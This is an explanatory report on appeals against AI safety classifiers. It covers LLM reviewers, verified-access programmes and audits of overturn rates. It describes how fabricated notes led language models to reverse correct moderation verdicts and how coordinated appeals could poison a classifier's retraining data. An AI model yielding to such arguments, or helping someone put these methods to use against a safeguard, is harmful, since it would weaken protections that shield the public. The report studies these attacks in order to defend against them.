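A second model helps only if its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against wrongful flags, and the second model wrongly flags 10% of harmless items. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would clear 900 of the appealed items. If it repeated 60% of the first model's mistakes, it would clear only 400.

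A model's overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of its value as a reviewer. Meta says its new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff, according to 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. Even if that is right, people may be better at catching the tools' mistakes.

Human review is slower, but it may cost less than operators imply. Anthropic's 398,000 ban appeals from the first half of 2026 would take about 33,000 hours to review at five minutes each, or 33 full-time reviewers over the six months. At half an hour each, they would take about 200 reviewers. Appeals about biology or malware also need specialists, who are harder to hire. Atreja and colleagues list bias and decision fatigue among the remaining problems with human review.

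In a mixed process, a model could grant clear, low-risk appeals and pass the rest to a person, so that only a person could reject an appeal. This also fits the legal requirement for human involvement in some decisions. Suppose the 1,000 wrongly flagged people appeal alongside 95 whom the classifier flagged correctly. A model that cleared 60% of the harmless cases and 5% of the harmful ones would leave about 490 for people to review. It would also clear about five harmful cases, which might be tolerable if they involved insults but not if they involved help with biological weapons.

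| Form of review | Speed | Cost | Independence | Exposure to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier | Seconds | Almost nothing | None, unless the operator has changed it | Same weaknesses as before |
| Second model | Seconds | Low | Partial | High if it reads the appellant's argument |
| Human reviewer | Minutes of work, often days of waiting | High | Good, if the first verdict is hidden | Plausible false stories, especially when the reviewer is tired |
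| Model grants, human refuses | Seconds or days | Medium | Good for refusals, partial for approvals | An attacker needs to fool only the model |

### When a model reads the argument

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested how easily a language model reverses a correct moderation decision. Models labeled posts from two datasets as hateful or normal, then judged each post again after seeing a fabricated note that supported the wrong label. The note was presented as the view of a trained human annotator.

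The mildest version of the note only stated disagreement, while others also gave arguments. The table shows roughly what share of its correct verdicts on social media posts each model reversed under the most elaborate version. The figures are proportional falls in accuracy, which closely match the reversal rates where the researchers report both.

| Model | Hateful posts relabelled as normal | Normal posts relabelled as hateful |
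|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 28% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28% | 51% |
| Claude 4.5 | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 8% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 89% |

The first column matters most for appeals, because an attacker who contests a block wants a harmful item declared harmless, while the second matters more when people report one another's posts. Simple disagreement reversed about 4% of GPT-5.1's correct verdicts on both hateful and normal posts, but it reversed 36% of Claude 4.5's correct verdicts on hateful posts and 65% on normal ones.

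The notes could also correct mistakes. Qwen3-8B initially labeled 76% of the posts correctly. Notes supporting the correct label raised this to as much as 97%, while notes supporting the wrong one lowered it to as little as 22%. An appeals reviewer that behaved this way would mostly give the decision requested in the last letter it read.

Newer models may resist such notes better, but being better at the original task doesn't guarantee it. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the larger models labelled posts more accurately than the smaller ones at first, but less accurately after reading the most elaborate notes. The results may overstate the danger, because a letter from a banned user carries less authority than a note from a trained annotator, and because what counts as hate speech is more open to interpretation than many safety rules.

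Telling the models to ignore the note and judge the text alone helped only partly. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 22% to 44%, still far below its original 76%, and Gemma4-E4B's rose by only about two percentage points. A neutral request to reconsider didn't help, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell further after one.

Adding an opposing note that supported the correct label brought Qwen3-8B's accuracy back to 54%. But the model labeled almost everything hateful, so it classified over 99% of hateful posts correctly but only 8% of normal ones. In an appeals process, it would reject nearly every appeal.

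Further training worked much better. In three small models, it cut the average accuracy loss from 60% to under 1% on hateful posts, and from 93% to 4% on normal ones. But the training data resembled the test data, so an unfamiliar kind of argument might still succeed.

### Judge the item first

Getting a verdict before the reviewer reads anything persuasive is safer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions, then showed them a different answer with reasoning. The models accepted the new answer 56% of the time when it came as a user's reply and 44% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side. They made better choices overall in the side-by-side comparison, but still abandoned a correct answer in about 31% of cases, so neutral framing is not enough.

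A second judge, whether a person or a model, should therefore first see only the item, its surrounding conversation and the rule, without the first verdict, the score or the appellant's letter. A model should judge in a fresh session. If the judge finds no violation, the appeal succeeds, however badly written the letter is. The operator can also mix in items that nobody has appealed, so the judge can't assume that every item was flagged.

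If the judge finds a violation, they next weigh facts that someone has checked. The chemistry teacher's letter might say that she works at a particular school, that her questions were for a lesson the following day and that the classifier obviously misunderstood her. The operator can confirm with the school that she works there and look for a lesson plan in her earlier conversations. Her claim that the classifier misunderstood her is an argument, so it gets no weight. Ideally, someone other than the judge extracts and checks the claims, so that the judge never reads the persuasive prose around them.

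A fact changes the result only if it changes how the rule applies. Being a teacher could explain why someone asked about a vigorous chemical reaction, but it wouldn't justify giving them instructions for making a nerve agent.

This procedure is harder on people who have an honest purpose but can't prove it. The judge can ask them a question or give them the benefit of the doubt when the possible harm is small. The evidence for the procedure comes from laboratory tasks, and neither Lu and colleagues nor Kim and Khashabi tested a working appeals process.

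### When every appeal gets the same refusal

A platform can keep accepting appeals after it has stopped reconsidering its decisions. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) cites a CBC report about a Toronto woman who lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her the case was closed and she couldn't appeal again. It never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. The trade site PPC Land reported that YouTube said in November 2025 that staff reviewed appeals manually, but creators posted evidence of rejections within two to five minutes.

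A ChatGPT subscriber described a similar refusal, which came after about an hour, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026). OpenAI had linked the account to one it had closed, which the subscriber denied owning.

These reports come mostly from users, and people who win their appeals have less reason to post about them. A quick answer also doesn't prove that no one reviewed the appeal. Meta says humans handle such decisions, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, but outsiders can't easily check this. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports that the board, which reviews Meta's moderation, has "due process concerns" about the company's account bans too.

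This failure can start without anyone planning it, when an operator sends appeals back to the classifier that made the original decision or shows reviewers little besides its verdict. Speed targets make it worse if refusing an appeal takes one click and approving one requires a written justification. Operators also notice wrong approvals when the person offends again, but they often miss wrong refusals because people who are wrongly refused usually leave.

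The operator's own records should contain signs of it:

- Reviewers decide long and short cases equally quickly, or without opening the evidence.
- Almost no decision differs from the classifier's, under any rule.
- New evidence, such as proof that someone hacked an account, never changes the result.
- Refusals continue at the usual rate while a known fault is causing wrongful bans.

After fixing a mass error, an operator knows which bans were wrong and can count how many of those people had already lost an appeal. That count is stronger evidence that appeal reviews miss mistakes than a low overturn rate alone, because most of the original decisions behind a low rate may have been right.

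Standard wording can protect the classifier while the reviewer still considers each case. To make sure reviewers do so, an operator can require them to record their blind verdict and the claims they checked before the software lets them choose an outcome. The operator can also require the same amount of paperwork for approvals and refusals, and judge reviewers on accuracy as well as speed.

An operator must also be able to reverse a refused appeal when it discovers its own mistake. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) describes losing an appeal shortly before the company fixed an error that had suspended many accounts. OpenAI staff replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually. But according to the support message quoted in the thread, staff couldn't reopen a final decision,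 even in cases reviewed before a wider fix. An operator should reopen those cases without waiting for another appeal.

### Learning from successful appeals

An overturned decision is often a sign of other mistakes. OpenAI banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account 11 days later, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). The company reportedly said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. If so, it should look for anyone else it banned for the same reason.

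When the classifier is at fault, the obvious remedy is to retrain it with the overturned cases labelled as harmless. This can fix real errors, but it also gives appellants some control over the training data. Coordinated appellants could teach the classifier to allow harmful requests through data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to change how a model behaves.

An attacker can poison a model using only ordinary user feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis* (July 2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues trained a small language model on 2,000 pieces of simulated user feedback, a tenth of it malicious. The attacker could only write prompts and vote on the answers. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false answer up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before.

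The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 honest ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34% to 73%. The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer about the invented animal or the news. But a safety classifier chooses between fixed options, so the multiple-choice results may be the closer comparison.

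*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) found that poisoning about 1% of a safety classifier's retraining data could make it flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that other attacks, which relabel harmful items as harmless in feedback data, may need an impractical amount of poisoned data. None of these studies used appeals, where a reviewer has to approve each example first. That review makes poisoning harder, but an attacker can still influence which examples the classifier learns from by choosing which harmless items to submit.

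### Safeguards before a rule changes

The most useful protection is to separate relief for the individual from changes to the classifier. The appellant gets a decision immediately, while the case is kept separate so that it can't affect anyone else.

Before acting on a group of cases, the operator should check whether the same mistake affects people with no apparent connection. It should count linked accounts as one source and limit how many examples each source can contribute. A percentage limit alone would be weak if Hillel and colleagues are right that the absolute number matters most. Better still, staff can use appeals to find the fault and then write the new training examples themselves.

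The operator then tests the retrained classifier on a fixed set of harmful cases that are never used for training. If the classifier's true miss rate on such cases is *r*, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If it misses none, the operator can be 95% confident that *r* is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000.

This assurance covers only harmful requests like those in the test. In most of the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the poisoned models did about as well as before on a general test of ability, so an ordinary test could miss the damage. The test set should include harmful requests that share the subject and style of the successful appeals. The operator also needs a second set for the final check, because if many attempted corrections are tested on the same set, one will eventually pass by luck.

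Staged release can catch some of the errors that the tests miss. The new version first runs beside the old one without affecting decisions, and reviewers read a sample of the requests on which the two versions disagree. The operator then uses the new version for a small share of traffic before extending it to everyone. These checks are useful even when no one is attacking the classifier. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) warns that small updates to an underlying model can silently break a classifier built on it, and advises operators not to rely on confidence scores to detect the failure.

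### Three hundred appeals about mushrooms

Suppose a biology classifier starts blocking questions about growing edible mushrooms at home, and 300 people appeal. Payment and network records link 40 of the accounts. (All the results below are invented.)

Reviewers first judge every request without reading the appeals. They find 255 of the 260 unconnected requests and 31 of the 40 linked ones harmless. All 286 people win their appeals, because a link between accounts doesn't make a harmless question dangerous, and the 40 linked requests might come from a gardening class. The other nine linked requests use the mushroom setting to ask about growing an unnamed organism. Reviewers refuse these after finding no verified fact that would justify answering.

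The classifier clearly has a fault, since 255 apparently unconnected people encountered it. This would still be true if 260 accounts were linked and only 40 were not, provided the 40 were genuine. The evidence for a fault depends on how many independent people report it, not on their share of the appeals.

The linked accounts matter more when the operator decides how far to loosen the filter. The operator should keep all 40 requests out of the training data, including the 31 harmless ones, because an attacker could have chosen those too. Forty examples would be 0.7% of a training set of 6,000. But if the operator used three paraphrases of each request to protect people's privacy, the 120 paraphrases would make up 2% of the set, twice the 1% that did so much damage in tests by Huang and colleagues.

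Staff instead write their own harmless questions about mushrooms and retrain the classifier on those. Specialists examine the nine refused requests and add any harmful ones to the test set. The new version catches all 300 harmful test cases, so the operator runs it for a week without acting on its decisions, then uses it on 1% of traffic.

If the linked accounts then send a large share of the newly allowed requests, the operator should stop and have specialists read those requests. It can withdraw the new version without reversing any of the 286 successful appeals, because reviewers decided each on its merits.

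## Verified access for people who are blocked repeatedly

A toxicologist who gets a false positive every working day could win every appeal and still be blocked the next morning. Retraining the classifier may not help her either, if the operator is blocking her kind of question on purpose. With verified access, the operator checks who she is and what she does, then loosens the filter for her account.

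### Why checking the person reveals less

An appeal decision depends on the wording of a request, so an attacker can use it to learn which wordings pass. A decision on an application for verified access depends instead on facts such as a company's registration number or an employee's qualifications. If those facts are unrelated to where the classifier's decision boundary lies, the decisions reveal nothing about it, however many people apply. A researcher who appeals 20 wrongful blocks a month could receive 240 rulings a year, which together could reveal up to 240 bits of information. One approved application could replace most of those appeals, and a dishonest applicant would learn only about the vetting rules, most of which the operator can publish anyway.

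This advantage ends once the operator approves someone. Anyone using the account can then see the looser filter's verdicts, probe that boundary too, and receive the answers it allows. An attacker who deceives an appeals reviewer gets one answer, but one who takes over a verified account and sends 200 requests a day can get up to 1,400 in a week. The operator may be slow to notice, because it expects alarming questions from that account. An operator that offers verified access therefore has to protect the accounts as well as vet their owners.

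### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for looser cybersecurity filters on its Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company replaced a single level of access with three tiers in October 2026. The table uses the terms of early December, from a later version of the same document. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a weakness.

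| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised high-risk testing of systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
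| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The October target was seven business days for every application. Individuals must have a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team applicants need evidence of their work. A testing firm can use a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with relevant certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted document. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

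The security controls address the risk of stolen accounts. Every tier requires multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password. Defense Access customers must replace their API keys, the credentials their software uses, at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026 they need a phishing-resistant login and can't use long-lived keys. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules, such as key expiry, but the company relies on applicants' own statements for others, such as background checks.

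Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and let people review automated safety flags. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's most capable models can keep that exemption for internal work.

Approval doesn't remove every block. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain prohibited in all tiers, and security work for clients needs separate permission. Anthropic warns that approved users may also find allowed work blocked, so they still need a way to contest individual decisions, though less often.

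### OpenAI's programmes and the gap in biology

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing, including exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they need a paid plan, stricter account-security settings, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that proves the account holder is present). Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* adds that Red organisations must enforce single sign-on and that, by default, API access to the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber works only from pre-approved network addresses.

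The lowest tiers of the two programmes differ in value. OpenAI's lowest tier, Blue, gives users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. An independent researcher therefore can't apply for looser filtering on those newer models. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its Mythos models.

In biology, OpenAI has a route for organisations but not for individuals. Its earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for select institutions, acknowledged that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the proposed research must fit the institution's mission. Applicants attest that they have controls against misuse by their own staff and promise to report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. They also agree to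 cover third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms, and OpenAI can end that access without a refund. GPT-Rosalind, a more capable life-sciences model, has a separate application. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says the model is open to organisations with business agreements and to academic labs at US universities.

Anthropic has no public process for requesting biology access on Claude Fable. It advises against using Fable for professional biology research, and its cybersecurity programme leaves the biology filters in place. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life-sciences professionals and had enrolled the first participants. On its Fable help page, Anthropic says only that it plans to consider ways to open up access for biology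 research, and it offers to notify people who are interested. For now, the toxicologist can use a weaker model and send feedback, but she can't get a different filter by proving who she is.

### The case against verification

Many of the objections appear in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a product engineer. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for weaknesses in his own product. It found one with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption from them, he would have had to wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any data-retention exemption, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

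He worried that identity documents would leak. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a contractor, Persona, holds the images, and that Anthropic looks at them only when needed, for example to review an appeal, and doesn't train models on them. Persona may use the data to improve its own fraud prevention. The limits on use reduce the exposure, but a database of passports is still a target. A better reply is that an identity check makes a ban harder to escape, because an attacker would need another person's document as well as another account. The check doesn't show what someone intends to do, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its identity and use-case questions "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

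Approval can be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, soon after Anthropic's programme began. But that was one early applicant, and even a two-day wait is too long for a hospital engineer who has just found malware on a server. Verification works best for people who apply before an emergency, so an operator could invite users to apply after a few wrongful blocks and explain the process to hospitals and small firms in advance.

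Independent researchers have a stronger complaint, because a faster process won't help someone who isn't eligible. A freelance penetration tester may have more experience than a company's whole team and still be limited to the lowest tier. The companies can reply that an organisation can control its staff's devices and has colleagues who may notice misuse, while a person working alone has neither check. That justifies extra safeguards, but not necessarily exclusion. An operator could let individuals do higher-risk work on a monitored computer that it controls, or accept a professional body as a sponsor.

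Foreign researchers can be excluded for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In October, Anthropic said it considered an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it says it can't approve accounts where the programme is unavailable. A government that can order a company to hand over its login is a real danger, but an honest applicant can't remove that danger by providing better evidence.

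Verification can also make exclusion by nationality easier. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. If it had held identity records for every user, it might have cut off only foreign nationals.

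### Gatekeepers and open-weight models

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in security used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI help decide which defenders get that access, and they also sell their own security tools. A firm building a rival code scanner may therefore need a competitor's permission to use the best model. The engineer suspected that Anthropic wanted to provoke regulation that would keep competitors out.

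*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access to a model carries the most risk, because a malicious user can steer it. Anthropic therefore gives some customers only finished results, such as a suggested patch, through its own scanner and partners' products. It also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. These measures spread the benefits more widely, but Anthropic still chooses the partners. OpenAI says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. Published criteria and an outside review of refusals would answer the objection better, since a rejected competitor could then find out whether a company had treated it like other applicants.

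The engineer's last point was that criminals don't apply for permission. They can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If such a model can already do a task, blocking the task on Claude mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. But the argument is weaker where the restricted model is much more capable. Anthropic says its early restricted release of Mythos gave defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. That benefit shrinks as open models catch up, so an operator should regularly test what those models can do and stop requiring verification for tasks where it no longer protects anyone.

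### Appealing a refused application

Anthropic's published appeal route has become weaker. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered a report or appeal form. The October version had no such form but listed five grounds that could count against an organisation:

- its main business is outside the programme's defensive purpose
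- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does
- its legal environment creates a risk of diversion or compelled access
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers
- it doesn't meet the requirements of the tier it applied for

By early December Anthropic had also removed the list, and instead told refused applicants that they could reapply after seven days. Reapplying helps someone who sent the wrong document, but it does much less for someone whose evidence was good the first time, because Anthropic doesn't promise to reconsider or explain the earlier decision.

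OpenAI lets some applicants retry, but its support staff can't override a refusal or describe the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an independent applicant reported passing the identity check and then getting the message "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". These two problems have different remedies, and the applicant couldn't tell from the message which one applied. Support said it had no way to find out or to escalate the case.

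Another user, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, lost access through what OpenAI acknowledged was its own error. They reapplied as instructed and got the same message. OpenAI has apologised, but says reapplying doesn't guarantee that access will be restored. A new check may be reasonable if the fault gave people access without a proper one, but anyone who fails it should be able to ask a person to review their case.

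Refused applications need review for the same reason that flags do. If few applicants are attackers, even careful vetting can refuse more honest people than attackers. Vetting will also let some attackers in, so approved users still need monitoring.

An operator can explain most refusals at little risk. It can say that a photo was unreadable, that the name on a certificate didn't match the application, that a security control was missing or that the programme doesn't cover the applicant's region. Honest applicants can act on these reasons or dispute them. Naming which of Anthropic's five grounds for refusal applied would reveal at most about 2.3 bits of information, none of it about the classifier's boundary. The operator should withhold how it detected a forged document and which signals connected the applicant to a banned account. In those cases it can say that the application failed a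 fraud check and offer a review by someone who can see the evidence.

People who lose access they already had need more than that, because they may have built their work around it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an account may have been stolen, it makes sense to suspend it before investigating. The operator should then contact the owner through details it verified earlier, since whoever stole the account may be reading its messages.

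## Checking whether appeals work, from inside and outside

Someone who loses an appeal would need records of many cases to tell whether the reviewer made a rare mistake or refuses nearly everyone. Companies mostly publish counts of appeals and reversals, which are weaker evidence about whether appeals work than they appear to be.

### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The last three rows of the table are calculated from those counts. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the original decision reversed.

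| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturn rate | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods and reversals about 25-fold, so the overturn rate roughly tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, its reviewers may have become more willing to correct mistakes, or a single large fault may explain many of the reversals. Readers can't tell which from the counts because Anthropic doesn't break them down by the reason for the ban. It also doesn't say whether the bans it overturned in a period date from that period.

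The true error rate would be 0.37% only if every wrongly banned person had appealed and won. It would be 10.6% only if the people who appealed were a random sample of everyone banned and reviewers had decided every case correctly. The people who appeal are unlikely to be a random sample, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts may open more instead of appealing, while a person with a year of work in one account has a strong reason to appeal. Other honest users miss the notice or give up.

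The two percentages imply very different numbers of mistakes. If 10.6% of all the bans were wrong, about 1.2 million people lost their accounts unfairly, which is 29 times the 42,000 who got them back. The true number could be even higher if reviewers reject many valid appeals.

Comparing companies by overturn rate is just as risky. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of appeals from Tumblr's EU users in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicate appeals. Tumblr may make more mistakes than Anthropic, or it may be more willing to admit them.

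### Successful appeals as a minimum

Appeal counts are more useful as a minimum than as an estimate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show how a platform's own records can prove that it missed an accuracy target. All three work at Meta. Their paper is purely theoretical, with no tests on platform data.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a specific group of decisions, such as all the posts a classifier removed under one rule, in one language, during March. Call the number of decisions *D*.
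2. Count how many of those same decisions the platform later reversed on appeal, whenever the reversal came. Call this *R*.
3. Each reversal is a mistake that the platform has admitted, so the total number of mistakes is at least *R*, and the error rate is at least *R*/*D*.
4. Compare *R*/*D* with the highest error rate the platform said in advance that it would accept, *b*. If *R*/*D* is larger, the platform missed its target.

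Some reversals aren't admissions of error. A platform may restore a post as a goodwill gesture, or because the user supplied evidence that the first reviewer didn't have. If a share ε of the reversals is of this kind, the platform missed its target when

(1 − ε)*R* / *D* > *b*.

In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has a target of at most 3% errors. The reversals alone amount to 4.7% of removals. Since 3% of a million is 30,000, the platform could have met its target only if at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals, or 36.2%, weren't real mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

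Reversals give a minimum for the number of mistakes even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, though this common objection to appeal data does matter for an estimate. If only the most persistent users appeal, *R* is smaller, but each reversal still counts as a mistake. The check also works before all the appeals have arrived. A platform heading for 47,000 reversals would pass 30,000 once about 64% of them were in.

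The conclusion holds only under certain conditions:

- Every reversal in *R* belongs to a decision in *D*, and no decision counts twice.
- The second reviewer saw the same evidence as the first and applied the same version of the rule, just as strictly.
- Reviewers are competent enough that ε covers the reversals they got wrong.
- The platform set its target before it knew the results, and meant it to apply to this group of decisions.

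When the check finds a problem, Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a breach of the first condition. For example, a platform might store appeal reversals in the same table as posts it restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. An investigator should rule that out before blaming the reviewers.

### When the check finds nothing

Anthropic's figures can't fail this check because its report doesn't include an error target. Suppose the company had promised that at most 0.3% of its bans would be wrong, which would allow 34,200 mistakes in the first half of 2026. With 42,000 reversals, it would have broken that promise unless at least 19% of them weren't mistakes. That is quite possible, since people who appeal often bring new facts, such as proof that someone stole the account. A promise of 0.1% would be much harder to defend, because 73% of the reversals would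 have to not be mistakes.

The check could not have disproved a promise of 5%. Appeals amounted to only 3.5% of bans, so it would have found nothing even if every appellant had won. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as "uninformative" instead of clean, and to set the dividing line between the two before they look at the data.

A platform can avoid a bad result on this check by granting fewer appeals, which lowers *R* without correcting any mistakes. The check also gives less protection to groups that rarely appeal, because they contribute few reversals.

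EU law does little to prevent this. It requires services to publish the precision of their automated removals (the share that were justified) and their recall (the share of rule-breaking content they caught), along with the method used to calculate them. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that it doesn't require a target in advance or specify what evidence the figures must come from. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, then improve its score by refusing more appeals. They propose making platforms publish a target set independently of appeals, but acknowledge that a platform might respond by choosing one so lax that it could never fall short.

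The same reasoning works for harmful content that a classifier misses. If a platform removes 1,000,000 posts itself and another 140,000 only after users report them, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000, or 87.7%. The method is less useful for a private chatbot, where the only person who sees a harmful answer is usually the one who asked for it.

### Random audits

To learn about people who didn't appeal, an operator has to review a random sample of their cases. About 11 million of Anthropic's bans from the first half of 2026 drew no appeal. Suppose the company picked 2,000 of these at random, and reviewers who didn't know the original verdict found that 60 were wrong. The estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3% to 3.8%, which implies roughly 250,000 to 410,000 wrongful bans among those 11 million. At half an hour per case, the audit would take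 1,000 hours, or six months' work for one full-time reviewer.

Rare categories need their own samples. If one ban in 1,000 came from the biology classifier, a sample of 2,000 bans would contain about two from that classifier.

The operator should also audit decided appeals. A blind second review of refused appeals shows how many should have been granted. The same review of granted appeals measures ε.

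Audits can also miss errors. If the classifier, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, the audit will show high accuracy and few appeals will succeed. Quality review doesn't guarantee improvement either. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

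Agarwal and colleagues first combined the two sources in an alarm that goes off when successful appeals exceed the audit's upper limit for errors, then proved that this alarm doesn't measure quality. Suppose an audit finds that 1% of removals are wrong, with an upper limit of 1.5%, so the alarm goes off if appeals overturn more than 1.5% of removals. If the true error rate rises to 10%, a sound audit will report about 10% and the limit will rise with it, so the alarm stays silent however bad the classifier gets. The alarm is still useful for detecting a faulty audit or mismatched records, which are the likely causes when it does go off.

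### Test appeals with known answers

An operator can also test reviewers with cases whose correct result it already knows. Specialists write requests that they agree are harmless, and staff send them from ordinary-looking accounts. The share that the classifier blocks gives an estimate of its false positive rate. Staff then appeal the blocked requests, along with some that really are harmful, without telling the reviewers that these are tests.

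The results help explain the overturn rate. Let *s* be the share of deserving appeals that reviewers grant, *h* the share of undeserving appeals that they grant by mistake, and *o* the overturn rate. The share of all appeals that deserve to succeed is then

*q* = (*o* − *h*) / (*s* − *h*).

The table applies this to Anthropic's overturn rate of 10.6% and its 398,000 appeals, assuming reviewers wrongly grant 2% of undeserving appeals. The test results in the first column are invented.

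| Deserving test appeals granted | Real appeals that deserved to win | Deserving appeals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12% | About 12,000 |
| 30% | 31% | About 86,000 |

The overturn rate is the same in both rows, but in the second, reviewers reject seven times as many appeals that should have succeeded. A test with 200 deserving appeals would easily distinguish the two cases, since its margin of error would be about six percentage points.

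The calculation works only if the test cases are about as hard as real ones. Specialists tend to write clear appeals, while a real appellant may write two confused lines in a second language. One solution is to reuse old appeals that several reviewers have since agreed on, with the personal details changed.

### Time to decision

Operators should measure waiting times as well as accuracy, but an average over closed cases can mislead. Suppose 100 people appeal, 80 get an answer after an average of five days, and the other 20 are still waiting after 60 days. The operator could report an average of five days, but the average wait across all 100 people is already 16 days and will keep rising until the last case closes.

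The operator should instead report how long it took to answer half of all appeals, and how long to answer 90%, with open cases included. In this example the second figure wouldn't exist yet, which would show a backlog. The operator should also publish separate figures for bans and blocked requests, because mixing them can hide a long wait for banned users, who have lost the most.

### Testing whether appeals help attackers

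None of these measures shows whether the appeal channel makes the classifier easier to evade. To test that, an operator can hire a red team (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission) and compare how much effort they need to evade the classifier with and without appeals.

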